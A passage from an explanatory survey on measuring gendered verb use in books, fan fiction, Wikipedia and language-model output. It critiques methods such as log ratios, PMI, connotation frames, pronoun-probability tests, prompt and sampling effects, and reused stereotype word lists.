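- the verb's count with each gender, along with the total number of pairs for each;
- the size of the difference, preferably as a ratio of rates;
- an interval, from resampled books where possible;
- the number of verbs tested and the correction used;
- the results at several cut-offs.

For "giggle", the first four items fit into two sentences: "'Giggle' occurs in 60 of 100,000 pairs with women and 20 of 200,000 with men, so its rate is 6 times as high with women (95 per cent interval 3.6 to 10, treating occurrences as independent). The difference is significant after a Bonferroni correction for 5,000 verbs."

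*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports much of this for a different kind of measurement. It estimates the effect of university education on the sentiment of generated text at 0.48 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.40 to 0.56. It reports the effect's significance after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction and states that the intervals are uncorrected.

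Reporting several cut-offs matters most for claims about whole lists of verbs. A researcher who finds that verbs associated with female nouns are more often about the body should report the same comparison for the top 25, 50, 100 and 200 verbs, and with minimum counts of, say, 5, 20 and 100. A difference that appears only in the top 200 depends on weakly gendered verbs, and one that disappears when the minimum count rises from 5 to 20 probably comes from rare verbs.

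## What the ranked verbs show about written English

Hoyle and colleagues printed twelve lists of verbs, one for each combination of gender, grammatical role and sentiment. The table gives examples from the eight positive and negative lists.

| | Positive verbs | Negative verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Men as subject | succeed, protect, prosper, rescue, win | murder, fight, kill, threaten, cheat |
| Women as subject | marry, smile, giggle, dance, adore | weep, gossip, scold, scream, faint |
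| Men as object | praise, thank, honor, reward, respect | defeat, depose, elect, bribe, murder |
| Women as object | marry, woo, kiss, protect, fondle | rape, violate, shame, terrify, drag |

Many of these verbs fit familiar stereotypes. Verbs with male subjects include "succeed" and "fight", while those with female subjects include "marry", "giggle", "weep" and "gossip". Men are more often the objects of "elect" and "defeat", and women of "woo" and "rape". "Murder", "kill" and "fight" are on the men's negative lists for both subjects and objects, so the books associate men with violence as both perpetrators and victims.

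"Protect" ranks high with men as its subject and with women as its object, which suggests stories in which men protect women. But subjects and objects were counted separately, so the lists don't show whether the men are protecting the women. For example, the men might be protecting their land while mothers protect the women.

Other verbs fit the stereotypes less well. The positive verbs with women as subject include "champion" and "surpass", those with men as subject include "comfort", and the negative verbs with men as object include "mock" and "bully". "Persecute" is on the lists for women as both subject and object, perhaps because the parser misread phrases such as "women persecuted for witchcraft".

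Each list has 25 verbs, so a reader can pick examples to support almost any summary. Hoyle and colleagues write that positive verbs for men tend to suggest virtuosity, as in "gallant" and "inspire", while those for women seem more trivial, as in "sprightly", "giggle" and "kiss". But "gallant" and "sprightly" are from their lists of adjectives, and "inspire" is from the list of verbs with men as the object, so someone else is inspiring the men.

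### Tests of meaning and sentiment

The significance tests are a better guide than selected examples. Hoyle and colleagues sorted the top 200 verbs in each list into 15 classes of meaning, such as body, motion, emotion and competition, using a resource by Miller and colleagues (1993). A verb with several meanings counts partly towards several classes.

Verbs with female nouns as their subjects were more often about the body than verbs with male nouns as their subjects. No class of verb differed significantly between women and men when the nouns were objects. Verbs showed fewer significant differences than adjectives, which were more often about the body and emotions when they described women than when they described men.

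The "body" category probably means something different for verbs than for adjectives. "Beautiful" describes how a woman looks to others. Hoyle and colleagues don't list the verbs behind their result, but likely candidates are "smile", "laugh", "weep" and "faint", which describe things a woman does or that happen to her. The result for adjectives therefore more directly supports Simone de Beauvoir's claim, which the paper cites, that women learn to experience their bodies as objects for others to look at.

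The verbs used with men and with women did not differ significantly in sentiment, whether the noun was the subject or the object. Of the verbs with men as object, 37 per cent were positive, 34 per cent negative and 30 per cent neutral. The figures for women were 36, 35 and 29 per cent. The only significant difference in sentiment was that adjectives for men were more often neutral.

Verbs can match in sentiment and still describe men and women differently, because "succeed" and "giggle" both count as positive, and "murder" and "weep" both count as negative. The test could also miss moderate differences, since it compares only 200 verbs with 200 others. If every verb were simply positive or not, the two shares of positive verbs would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be significant at the study's chosen level. The actual threshold is probably lower, because the lexicon divides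 most verbs among the three sentiments.

### Comparison with people's beliefs

Hoyle and colleagues checked their model against older psychological studies of gender stereotypes, but only for adjectives. Williams and Bennett (1975) had labelled 63 adjectives as stereotypically male or female, and the model's output had a correlation of 0.59 with these labels. For 300 adjectives that Williams and Best rated on a continuous scale in two later studies, the correlation was 0.33. When the researchers reduced these ratings to "male" or "female", the model's output matched 64 per cent of them. The longer list may include more adjectives that people don't associate strongly with either gender, which would make agreement harder.

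These figures don't validate the verb lists. The model might match people's beliefs better for adjectives than for verbs, because a stereotype is often a belief about what someone is like, which adjectives express directly. Verbs also had fewer significant differences in meaning.

The closest comparison for verbs is the older one by Herdağdelen and Baroni, in which people's ratings of everyday actions agreed only weakly to moderately with the text. Those actions were phrases, and in many of them the gendered part is not the verb. For example, raters placed "make doll" at the feminine end of the scale, but a count of verbs would include only "make".

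The raters also disagreed with each other, so no ranking of verbs could match everyone's beliefs. On average, a rater's answer matched the majority of the other raters 44 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing among the six options.

### Amateur fiction

Fast and colleagues found similar patterns in about 600,000 stories from Wattpad. They took 16 stereotypes, such as violent men and submissive women, from earlier research on film, television and other media. Paid workers judged which of the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives belonged to each stereotype. The researchers then compared how often each stereotype's words described male and female characters, after adjusting for how often each gender appeared.

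All 16 categories of words were significantly more common with one gender, but some of the differences were small. Words for strength were 2.02 times as common with men, and words for weakness 1.73 times as common with women. The ratio was 1.66 for submissive words with women, but only 1.10 for violent words with men and 1.03 for emotional words with women.

Individual verbs often have larger ratios. Male characters "kill" at 1.5 times the female rate, and female characters "scream" at 2.2 times the male rate. Female characters also "giggle" far more often than male characters, although the paper gives the ratio as 4.9 in one place and 6.7 in another.

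"Scream", "giggle" and "kill" lean towards the same gender in Hoyle and colleagues' books as on Wattpad, but "kiss" doesn't. In the books, it is among the positive verbs for women, both as subject and as object, while on Wattpad men kiss at 2.4 times the rate of women. One possible reason is that Fast and colleagues counted only "he" and "she" as subjects. If many of the stories have a female narrator, this method counts "he kissed me" for men but leaves out "I kissed him".

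Words associated with female characters on Wattpad were also less often verbs than those associated with male characters. Of the 222 words significantly associated with female characters, 72 per cent were adjectives, compared with 47 per cent of the 187 words for male characters. In *The Cinderella Complex*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) also found that verbs made up a larger share of the words around male characters' names in 7,226 books, 6,087 film synopses and 1,109 film scripts. They counted any verb within five words of a name, so some of these verbs describe what other characters do. A ranking of verbs does not show how often verbs are used for each gender, because it compares verbs only with other verbs.

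### Wikipedia biographies

Sun and Peng collected data on 10,412 celebrities and analysed 7,854 sections of their Wikipedia pages. The events most typical of female writers' career sections were "divorce", "marriage", "involve", "organize" and "wedding". For male writers they were "argue", "election", "protest", "rise" and "shoot". Marriage, weddings or divorce were among women's top five career events in all of the eight occupations except artists, chefs and musicians.

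The paper doesn't report how much more often "divorce" appears on women's pages. Its effect sizes instead measure whether, in a set of word embeddings, events typical of women are closer to words such as "she" and events typical of men are closer to words such as "he". Scores range from −2 to 2, and a negative score means that the events were closer to words for the opposite gender. For career sections, the score was 1.51 for writers, 0.88 for actors, −0.38 for chefs and −0.41 for musicians.

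Sun and Peng also call their results significant, but they mean that the events are common, and they report no significance test for them. The events typical of one gender are among the 10 per cent most frequent for that gender and the 40 per cent most frequent for the other. The lists therefore don't consist of rare words, but these frequencies don't show how much of the difference is due to chance.

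Their best evidence of unequal treatment is how Wikipedia described one marriage. The actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers eloped to Arizona in 1930. Wikipedia put this under "Career" on Young's page and under "Personal Life" on Withers's. The event was the same for both, so the difference must come from how editors wrote about it, whereas comparisons of counts usually can't rule out that the women and men had done different things. One couple can't show how common the practice is.

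### Uneven events and uneven reporting

A verb can appear more often with one gender because the events it describes involve that gender more often. Hoyle and colleagues say that women are almost always the object of "rape" in their corpus, and that this matches reality. "Elect" probably leans towards men for a similar reason, since men held nearly all elected offices for most of the period the books cover. In these cases the text may accurately record violence against women or their exclusion from politics, so the skew is not evidence that the writers held a stereotype. Stereotypes may still have contributed to the events.

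Text also differs from the world because people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), call this difference reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "exhaled" 169,000 times. They also found more than twice as many mentions of plane crashes as of motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. They suggest that people leave out what their readers already know and prefer to write about what interests them.

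Reporting bias does not necessarily affect a comparison between genders. If writers exaggerate the frequency of murder equally for men and women, the exaggeration cancels out. To see this, let E be the number of times that people of one gender do something, and r the share of those times that writers report. The log ratio is then:

log ratio = ln (E_women ÷ E_men) + ln (r_women ÷ r_men) − ln (all female pairs ÷ all male pairs)

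The last term is the same for every verb, so only the first two affect the ranking. The first measures the actual difference between the genders, and the second measures the difference in how likely writers are to report the action for each gender. If writers are equally likely to report it for both, the second term is zero.

Gender differences in behaviour and in reporting can cancel out when they run in opposite directions. Suppose women cry twice as often as men, but writers are four times as likely to mention it when a man cries. In the invented text from the earlier sections, which has half as many pairs for women as for men, the log ratio of "cry" is ln 2 − ln 4 − ln 0.5, which is zero, so the verb looks neutral.

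A word can even skew toward the gender opposite to its stereotype. People rate "effeminate" as highly feminine, but Hoyle and colleagues found it applied only to men in their corpus, which they attribute to reporting bias. The word's meaning is probably part of the reason too, since it is mainly a criticism of men who behave in ways people expect of women. The skew does reflect a stereotype, but a ranking would put the word on the men's list.

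Fiction is different because its events are invented. If female characters in a novel giggle more than male ones, the author chose to write them that way. The skew in the stories Fast and colleagues studied therefore shows how the writers portray women, but it doesn't prove that the writers hold particular beliefs about them, because they may be imitating what they have seen.

### Genre, period and author

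Hoyle and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for each text's genre or its author's background, and that depictions of men and women changed over the centuries their corpus covers. Each of these could make verbs look gendered when they are not.

Suppose the invented text consists of novels and histories. The novels have 80,000 pairs with women and 60,000 with men, and the histories have 20,000 with women and 140,000 with men. "Smile" makes up 1 per cent of the pairs for both genders in the novels and never occurs in the histories. Its rate in the whole text is then 0.8 per cent with women and 0.3 per cent with men, which gives a log ratio of 0.98. "Smile" looks clearly female, although neither genre uses it more for women, because novels supply 80 per cent of the pairs with women and only 30 per cent of the pairs with men.

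The same can happen with time. If recent books mention women more often than older ones do, verbs that have become more common will be more strongly associated with women. Hoyle and colleagues planned to study change over time later, but their published lists combine all the years.

*Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction* (Neugarten, 2025) summarizes studies with conflicting findings on whether gender differences in fiction have faded. Underwood and colleagues (2018) found that the differences between male and female characters in English-language fiction became less marked over 170 years. Smeets (2023) compared Dutch novels from the 1960s with novels from 2013 and found that the descriptions of characters remained stereotypical. A verb list that covers several centuries can't show whether a verb such as "faint" is still typical of women in recent books.

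Some of the Wattpad results suggest that genre and author do not explain all of the gender differences. Fast and colleagues repeated their comparison in each of 20 genres, and 11 of the 16 stereotypes leaned towards the same gender in every genre. Words for anger were an exception, leaning slightly towards men overall but towards women in fantasy, teen fiction and "chick lit".

Male and female writers on Wattpad also described men and women in much the same way. The male-to-female ratios for common verbs and adjectives had a correlation of 0.98 between the two groups of writers, and 94 per cent of the words leaned towards the same gender in both. Male characters were 2.13 times as likely as female characters to "punch" in one group's stories and 2.0 times as likely in the other's. But amateur writers on one modern website may have more in common with each other than writers of books printed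 since 1520 do.

### What a verb implies about power

A list of verbs shows who acts, but not who is in control. In "he implored the tribunal to show mercy", the man is the subject, but the tribunal has the power. If he "demanded" mercy, the verb would imply that he had authority over the tribunal. Sap, Prasetio and colleagues use these examples in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (2017) to explain a lexicon that records such implications.

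Their lexicon builds on *Connotation Frames* (2015), which proposed recording several things a verb implies about its subject and object, such as the writer's attitude towards them and how the event affects them. Its example is "violate", which Hoyle and colleagues also list among the negative verbs with women as object. Their model gives the verb only a sentiment, so it doesn't show whether the negative feeling is about the violator or the person violated.

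Sap and colleagues added two scores:

- Power is whether the verb implies that the subject has more authority than the object, or less. "Dominate" gives the subject more, and "honor" gives the object more.
- Agency is whether the verb makes the subject seem decisive and able to drive the story. "Determine" implies high agency, and "wait" implies low agency.

Agency and power can differ. In "she amuses him", an example from *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019), the woman has high agency but the man has more power.

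Three crowdworkers scored each of 1,700 verbs for power and 2,000 for agency. They saw the verbs with placeholders, as in "X rescued Y", so that a character's gender would not influence them. Their agreement was low, at 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Most disagreements were between a middle score and a high or low one, and the workers rarely gave opposite scores.

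Sap and colleagues then applied the lexicon to about 21,000 characters in 772 film scripts, after parsing the scripts to find which character was the subject of each verb. A character whose use of high-agency verbs was one standard deviation above another's had 61 per cent lower odds of being female. The odds were 37 per cent lower for verbs that give the subject power and 32 per cent higher for low-agency verbs. There was no significant difference for verbs that give the object more power. These results held after controlling for genre and individual film, controls that Hoyle and colleagues' study of books lacked.

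About 73 per cent of the verbs in the lexicon give more power to the subject, so a character who is often a subject will usually get a high power score whatever the verbs are. The score also needs verbs that take an object. "Giggle", "weep" and "faint" are among the verbs that set women apart in the books, but they take no object, so they don't show power over another person.

*Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) extended this approach by replacing the placeholders with sentences from newspapers and collecting scores for 300 verbs in each of English, Spanish and Russian. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) applies the same ideas to Wikipedia's accounts of wars, where "defeated" implies that the subject has power and "survived" suggests vulnerability.

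Antoniak, Field and colleagues released *Riveter* (2023), a software package that makes the lexicons easier to use. It parses a text, links names and pronouns that refer to the same person, finds each person's verbs and adds up the verbs' scores. *Riveter* can show how two particular characters relate to each other, which separate verb lists for men and women can't.

Neugarten tested the software on 745 fan-fiction stories about Hades, the Greek god of the underworld, and Persephone, whom he abducts in many versions of the myth. Male characters scored higher than female characters on both power and agency. Neugarten then checked the scores for one 551-word story by hand and judged 89 per cent of the agency scores correct, but only 57 per cent of the power scores. Neugarten had deliberately chosen a hard test, a story full of metaphor and allusion.

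One mistake in that story involved the verb "shake", which the lexicon treats as a sign of power over the object. That makes sense for "he shakes her violently" but not for "he shakes his head". In the second case, the software raised the man's power score because he was the subject and lowered it by the same amount because the head was his. Neither a lexicon of bare verbs nor a ranking by deviation can distinguish these uses.

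### Returning to the sentences

The main advantage of counting verbs is that a researcher with the text can look up the sentences behind a result and check what they mean. Sun and Peng read the sentences behind the events they found most typical of each gender and discarded their software's mistakes. They then replaced the names and pronouns to check whether the software detected the same event equally well for women and men. It mostly did, and they corrected the counts where the difference was large.

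Reading the sentences in which a verb appears can also settle what it implies. In the stories Neugarten studied, Persephone smiles 115 times and Hades 68 times, although the software found nearly as many mentions of Hades as of Persephone. The lexicon counts smiling as a sign of agency, but smiling could equally be a sign of deference. Neugarten looked at examples and found that the characters mostly smiled because they were happy, not to please or reassure somebody else.

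## Counting verbs in what language models produce

A corpus of books exists before anyone counts its verbs. A language model has no fixed body of text, so a researcher first has to get words or probabilities out of it. There are three main ways to do this:

- Have the model write stories or other texts, parse them, and count subject and object pairs as in a book.
- Put a blank beside a person's name and collect the words the model predicts for it.
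- Write a sentence around a verb and compare the probabilities the model gives to "he" and "she".

| Method | In place of the corpus count | Baseline | Separates subjects from objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing generated text | pairs in texts written to the researcher's prompts | the verb's rate in all the generated text, or with the other gender | yes |
| Blank beside a name | the words the model ranks highest for each name | the word's share of the predictions for all names | no |
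| Comparing pronouns | the probabilities of "he" and "she" in a sentence with the verb | the same probabilities with other verbs | yes, if the sentence fixes the role |

Corpus counts give the rate of a verb with each gender, whereas pronoun probabilities give the chance of each gender with a verb. Subtracting the overall imbalance between men and women, as with raw counts, converts one into the other:

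log ratio = ln [ p(she | verb) ÷ p(he | verb) ] − ln [ p(she) ÷ p(he) ]

Without the last term, most verbs would look male in a model that is more likely to produce "he" than "she" whatever the verb. A researcher can estimate that term by putting many other verbs into the same sentence.

### A blank beside a politician's name

In *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models*, first released in 2021 and revised in 2023, Stańczak and colleagues used a fill-in-the-blank method. They took the names and genders of about 250,000 politicians from Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database. The English list has 206,493 men, 44,703 women and 66 people of other genders, who were too few to include in the statistical model. The study covered Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The paper gives the number of language model architectures as six, but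 it lists five families of English models, including BERT and RoBERTa, and three multilingual ones, all now several generations old.

The procedure had four steps.

1. Give the model a name, such as "Narendra Modi", with a blank before or after it, depending on the language.
2. Rank the words that could fill the blank by their probability.
3. Keep the most probable adjectives and verbs, and reduce them to lemmas. For English, the researchers kept the top 20 of each.
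4. Calculate each word's PMI with each gender, and fit Hoyle and colleagues' model with the politician's gender as the only feature of the name.

The 2021 version of the paper weights each predicted word by its probability. The formulas in the 2023 version count each of the top 20 verbs for a name once, so a verb with a probability of 30 per cent counts as much as one with 0.1 per cent, and the 21st verb doesn't count. These formulas also treat the words as independent samples, although the 20 verbs for a name come from a single ranked list.

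This procedure doesn't parse sentences, so it can't distinguish what people do from what others do to them. For male politicians, the predicted verbs included "sentence" in Chinese and "arrest" in Russian. A politician who orders arrests and one whom the police arrest would both add to the count for "arrest".

Stańczak and colleagues considered keeping the role by taking parsed sentences with a person as the subject, replacing the person with a politician's name, and having the model predict the verb. They rejected this because the other words in the sentence would influence the prediction. But those words would be the same for every name, so much of their influence should cancel out when comparing men with women. Very short sentences, with the name and a blank followed or preceded by "them", would also fix the role while adding few other words.

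Adjectives and verbs were also harder to identify without a sentence, because software that labels parts of speech relies on context. The researchers instead kept any word that appeared as an adjective or verb in a collection of parsed sentences. As a result, the paper's lists of adjectives include "women", "couple" and "agriculture". "Bella", "misty" and "stormy" also scored as strongly female. They might be first names that the models put in front of a surname, though the paper doesn't discuss this.

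### What the models predicted

In English, 13 of the 15 words with the largest PMI differences are associated more with women, including "blonde", "fragile", "divorced" and "pregnant". The other two, "bolshevik" and "capitalist", are associated more with men. The highest PMI values are 1.7 for women and 0.2 for men, but both are close to the maximum possible for that gender, because women make up only about 18 per cent of the politicians. Subtracting a word's PMI with men from its PMI with women gives a fairer comparison. The difference is 3.9 for "blonde" and −3.6 for "capitalist", so "capitalist" is roughly 37 times as common with men as with women.

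Stańczak and colleagues conclude that the models also use men's words for women but seldom use women's words for men. The largest deviations in their fitted model are 3.4 for women and 1.5 for men, but about 82 per cent of the predictions are for men, so men dominate the background and their words have less room to deviate from it. The PMI values for "capitalist" and "bolshevik" show that at least some men's words are very rare with women. The association of "bolshevik" with men may also be accurate, if most of the Bolsheviks in the database were men.

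The paper's sentiment results concern adjectives, not verbs. Among the 100 adjectives with the largest deviations for each gender, most of the English models had more negative words for men than for women. The researchers attribute this to a few strongly positive words for women, such as "beloved". In the multilingual models, which gender had more negative adjectives depended on the language. The table gives the estimated share of negative adjectives for multilingual BERT, calculated by adding the paper's effect for each language to its baseline values for Arabic.

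| Language | Negative, men | Negative, women |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 30% |
| French | 33% | 39% |
| Hindi | 30% | 35% |
| Arabic | 31% | 33% |
| Russian | 29% | 30% |
| Spanish | 28% | 29% |
| Chinese | 28% | 27% |

The paper contradicts itself on French, saying in one place that the descriptions of women were less positive and in another that those of men were more negative. The estimates fit the first statement. Some of the variation may come from the sentiment lexica, which the researchers had to build for every language except English. The French lexicon scored 73 out of 100 when they tested it on whole texts, compared with 97 for a classifier trained on the task.

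Model size had no consistent effect. Among the English models, those labelled "large" had 3.5 percentage points more negative words for women than the smallest size, which would narrow the gender gap. The largest size, which only the ALBERT family had, had 10 points more negative words for men, which would widen it. None of the models had more than 570 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so this finding may not hold for today's much larger models.

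### "Him" or "her" without an occupation

Many pronoun tests use sentences about occupations, so a preference for "he" may come from the job rather than the verb. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, tried to separate the two effects. They used 837 sentence templates such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by", followed by "him" or "her". In a second set, "someone" replaced the occupation. The pronoun after "by" refers to the person who acts, but a corpus count limited to the label nsubj would miss it.

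For the recipe sentence, GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, gave "her" 53 per cent of the probability shared by the two pronouns. Replacing "the chef" with "someone" raised that share to 65 per cent. Across all the sentences, replacing the occupation with "someone" raised it from 48 to 60 per cent, so the occupations had made the model more likely to choose "him".

To estimate the effect of the verb, Sabir and Sharma combined the model's probability with the similarity between the pronoun and the verb in a separate set of word embeddings:

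score = p(pronoun | sentence) ^ (1 − similarity of pronoun and verb)

They repeated this with five sets of embeddings. With occupations, the verb score leaned towards "him" in three of the five, and they conclude that action verbs are biased towards men. Without occupations, it leaned towards "her" in all five. The scores for object nouns, such as "recipe", leaned towards "her" in both versions with every set.

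The formula makes these results hard to interpret. Suppose the model gives each pronoun a probability of 10 per cent, and the embeddings give "crafted" a similarity of 0.2 to "him" and 0.3 to "her". The scores are then 0.16 and 0.20, which gives "her" 56 per cent of the total even though the model has no preference. If each pronoun instead had a probability of 1 per cent, the same similarities would give "her" 61 per cent. The score therefore depends on the embeddings and on how likely any pronoun is at that point. A more direct test would change only the verb, for example from "crafted" to "stolen", and measure how the model's own probabilities change.

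The choice of sentences also has a large effect. On WinoBias, an older set of test sentences about occupations, the same formula gave "him" 81 to 93 per cent for verbs, compared with 46 to 55 per cent on the new sentences that had occupations. Part of this gap may come from a change in the calculation, because pronouns can appear anywhere in a WinoBias sentence and the researchers therefore averaged the probability over the whole sentence.

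### Comparing a verb with other verbs

With four of the five sets of embeddings, Sabir and Sharma's scores were more male for verbs than for nouns, with or without occupations. Guilbeault and Desikan found the same pattern on average across their 12 models, using 6,198 verbs and 6,524 nouns for things. They excluded words such as "waitress" and nouns for people, so the result doesn't come from words that name a gender. Their gender scores are measured in standard deviations from the average for the model's vocabulary. Verbs leaned male in every model, by an average of 0.18, while nouns for things averaged 0.12 towards female. The average gap was 0.29 after rounding, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.16 to 0.42.

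A verb that scores 0.10 towards male is more male than the average word but less male than the average verb. To find which verbs distinguish men from women, a researcher should compare it with other verbs and treat it as slightly female. If the question is whether verbs as a whole lean male, the researcher should keep the original zero, because subtracting the average verb's score would remove the effect being measured.

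The choice affects how many verbs count as male or female but not how the verbs rank, since it subtracts the same amount from every verb's score. Embeddings need this correction, as do pronoun probabilities when a researcher leaves out the last term of the formula at the start of this section. Log ratios from parsed text don't need it because they already compare verbs with other verbs.

Even the average verb may be too broad a baseline. Guilbeault and Desikan found that abstract words lean more towards men than concrete words do. Among verbs for creating things, the most abstract third scored 0.18 towards male and the most concrete third 0.21 towards female. If "knit" leans female, that may be partly because knitting is concrete. Comparing it with equally concrete verbs would remove this effect. But Guilbeault and Desikan regard the link between men and abstraction as a stereotype in itself,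 so removing it could hide some of what the researcher wants to measure.

### Prompts

A model's text, unlike a book's, depends on the researcher's prompt. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* shows how directly a prompt can affect word counts. It gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that crowdworkers had received when they wrote the sentences studied by Rudinger and colleagues, then ranked the words in the models' sentences by their PMI with words such as "man" and "woman". In both the human and the model text, words for men were associated with violence, work and physical activity. The analysis didn't parse the sentences, so the ranking doesn't show who did what.

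One of the example sentences in the instructions contained "someone" and "catch". Both words became typical of the sentences Llama 2 wrote for that part of the task, and "catch" was among the ten most common telltale words there. If an example about a boy contains "catch", a verb count could record the researcher's wording as a male association in the model.

Giving a character a personality can also change the results. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had six models write 23,400 short texts in the role of an Indian worker. The prompts specified an occupation and usually also a gender and a personality, such as narcissistic or agreeable. Among the English texts from Google's small model Gemma 3, 33 per cent leaned towards male stereotypes on the researchers' scale when the prompt gave no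 personality, compared with 54 per cent when it gave one. For Mixtral, the share rose only from 55 to 56 per cent. A result from a single prompt may therefore not hold for another prompt or another model.

Many of these texts are also in the first person, because the prompts begin "You are". A count of "he" and "she" would miss the main character and record only other people. The researcher would have to count "I" as male or female according to the prompt, or ask for stories in the third person.

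### Sampling settings and repetition

The software that picks each word has settings that change the size of the deviations. The most common is temperature, which raises each probability to the power of 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a verb chosen directly after "she" or "he", this gives:

log ratio in the output = (1/T) × log ratio in the model + a constant

Kumar and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for most of their models, which multiplies every log ratio by 1.43 and adds a constant that is the same for every verb. If the constant is zero, a verb that the model gives six times the probability after "she" as after "he" would appear about 13 times as often after "she" in the text. The order of the verbs stays the same, but more of them would pass a fixed cut-off, such as a log ratio of 2.

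Another setting, top-p, limits the choice to the most likely words. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* and Kumar and colleagues both set it to 0.9, so the software picks only from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to at least 90 per cent. A verb could just make it into this group after "she" but narrowly miss it after "he". It would then never appear directly after "he", and its log ratio would be infinite even if its two probabilities were nearly equal. Measuring the probabilities directly avoids this problem.

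Models also repeat phrases. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, each model wrote about 134,000 sentences. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times each. If such a phrase happened to follow female nouns more often than male ones, "swim" or "sit" would rank as a female verb on what looked like a huge amount of evidence, and a minimum count would not filter it out.

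Generating more text doesn't necessarily help. Kumar and colleagues generated five texts from each of 36 prompts for one occupation and found them almost identical in meaning, with an average distance of about 0.01 on a scale where 0 means identical. They took this as a sign that their results were stable, but it also means that the extra texts add little evidence. Suppose "giggle" occurs 60 times with women and 20 times with men, but in sets of five nearly identical texts. Those counts amount to only about 12 and 4 independent occurrences, and the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the rates widens from 3.6–10 to 1.9–19. Resampling whole prompts, each with all its texts, would account for this, just as resampling whole books does.

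### Equal numbers of men and women

A developer could train a model to write about women as often as men, or to give "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "The engineer said that". Either change may not affect which verbs the model uses for each gender. If a text mentions women more often but with the same mix of verbs, the log ratios stay the same. A model could therefore show no bias on a pronoun test about occupations and still write stories in which women giggle and men command.

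Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with two texts that Llama 3.3 wrote about a domestic worker with a psychopathic personality. The prompts differ only in the worker's gender. The woman secretly sells her employer's cooking oil and plans to put extra spices in the food to cause a stomach ache. The man orders biryani at the household's expense and considers a nap. The researchers chose this pair as an example, so it can't show how common such differences are. It shows that a model can still have men and women do different things when they get the same number of texts and the same job.

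### An old ranking as a measuring instrument

To score their texts, Kumar and colleagues compiled lists of about 200 male and 200 female stereotype words, citing Fast and colleagues and Hoyle and colleagues as sources. They put the words into short sentences and averaged the embeddings to get one male and one female reference point. A sentence in a text counts as male-leaning if it is closer to the male point, and the most extreme sentence determines the text's score.

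The English lists clearly draw on Hoyle and colleagues' tables. All 41 nouns are on their 2019 list of gendered nouns, including "postwoman" and "wizard". The new female list contains 59 of the 68 different verbs they printed for women as subject.

The reused lists still contain their original errors. They count "fell", probably a lemmatizer's mistake for "fall", as a female stereotype, along with "fee" and "exclaim". The female adjectives include "diabetic" and "russian", and the male ones include "welsh" and "feudatory". A nurse's report that mentions a diabetic patient could therefore score as more female, though only slightly, because each word is one of 200.

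The lists also merge subjects with objects. Hoyle and colleagues found "rape", "drag" and "terrify" with women as the object, and "laugh" and "scold" with women as the subject, but all five verbs are on the female list. A sentence would therefore move towards the female reference point whether a woman terrifies someone or someone terrifies her. Seventeen verbs, including "fight", "kiss" and "protect", are on both the male and the female list, which pulls the two reference points closer together.

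The printed word lists don't match the paper's description. The paper gives "engineer", "decisive" and "dominates" as examples of male words and "caregiver", "empathetic" and "supports" as examples of female ones. None of the six is on the corresponding English list, and "support" is on the male list. The Hindi lists are supposed to be translations of the English ones, but they include words with no counterpart on the English lists, such as those for "mathematics" and "hammer" on the male side and "knits" and "applies lipstick" on the female side. A difference between the English and Hindi results could therefore come from the lists rather than the models.

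Kumar and colleagues also had three people compare 100 pairs of texts, each with one text written with a personality prompt and one without. The majority judged the text with the prompt more stereotyped in 66 per cent of the English pairs and 72 per cent of the Hindi pairs. This supports the claim that personality prompts increase stereotyping, but it doesn't validate the word lists, because the paper doesn't report how often the judges' choices matched the scores.

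## Whether skewed text predicts a skewed model

People often go straight from a list of gendered verbs to a claim about language models. The argument has three steps:

1. The text is skewed. In the invented text, for example, the rate of "giggle" is six times as high with women as with men.
2. A developer trained the model on that text.
3. The model is therefore skewed in the same way, and gives "giggle" a higher probability after "she" than after "he".

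Skewed text is a sound reason to expect a skewed model, because training teaches a model to predict the next word, and the best possible predictions match how often each word comes next in the text. If "giggle" follows "she" six times as often as it follows "he", a perfectly trained model would reproduce that ratio.

However, the conclusion also depends on three other assumptions. The researcher must have counted the text that the developer used, training must have picked up the pattern that the researcher counted, such as a verb and its grammatical subject, and later training must not have changed that pattern. Any of these assumptions can fail. For instance, Hoyle and colleagues' lists come from books, but many developers rely mainly on web pages.

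### Sentences without strongly gendered words

If a model's skew comes from skewed words in its training text, the model should be neutral on sentences without such words. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested this on 28 models, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones.

They counted words in the Pile, a public collection of English text that several developers have used for training. A word counted as occurring with "she" or "he" if it was in the same ten-word window, whatever the grammar. Its score was its PMI with "she" minus its PMI with "he". They then built the test in four steps:

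1. They picked 500 words with scores between −0.263 and 0.263.
2. They had ChatGPT write short sentences that contained one of these words and a pronoun, without implying a gender.
3. They made a second version of each sentence with the other pronoun, and dropped the pair if ChatGPT judged either version unnatural.
4. They discarded every sentence with a word that scored beyond a cut-off, either 0.80 or 0.65, in either direction.

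One surviving pair was "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". A model counted as neutral on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The models were neutral on only 9 to 41 per cent of the stereotype-free sentences.

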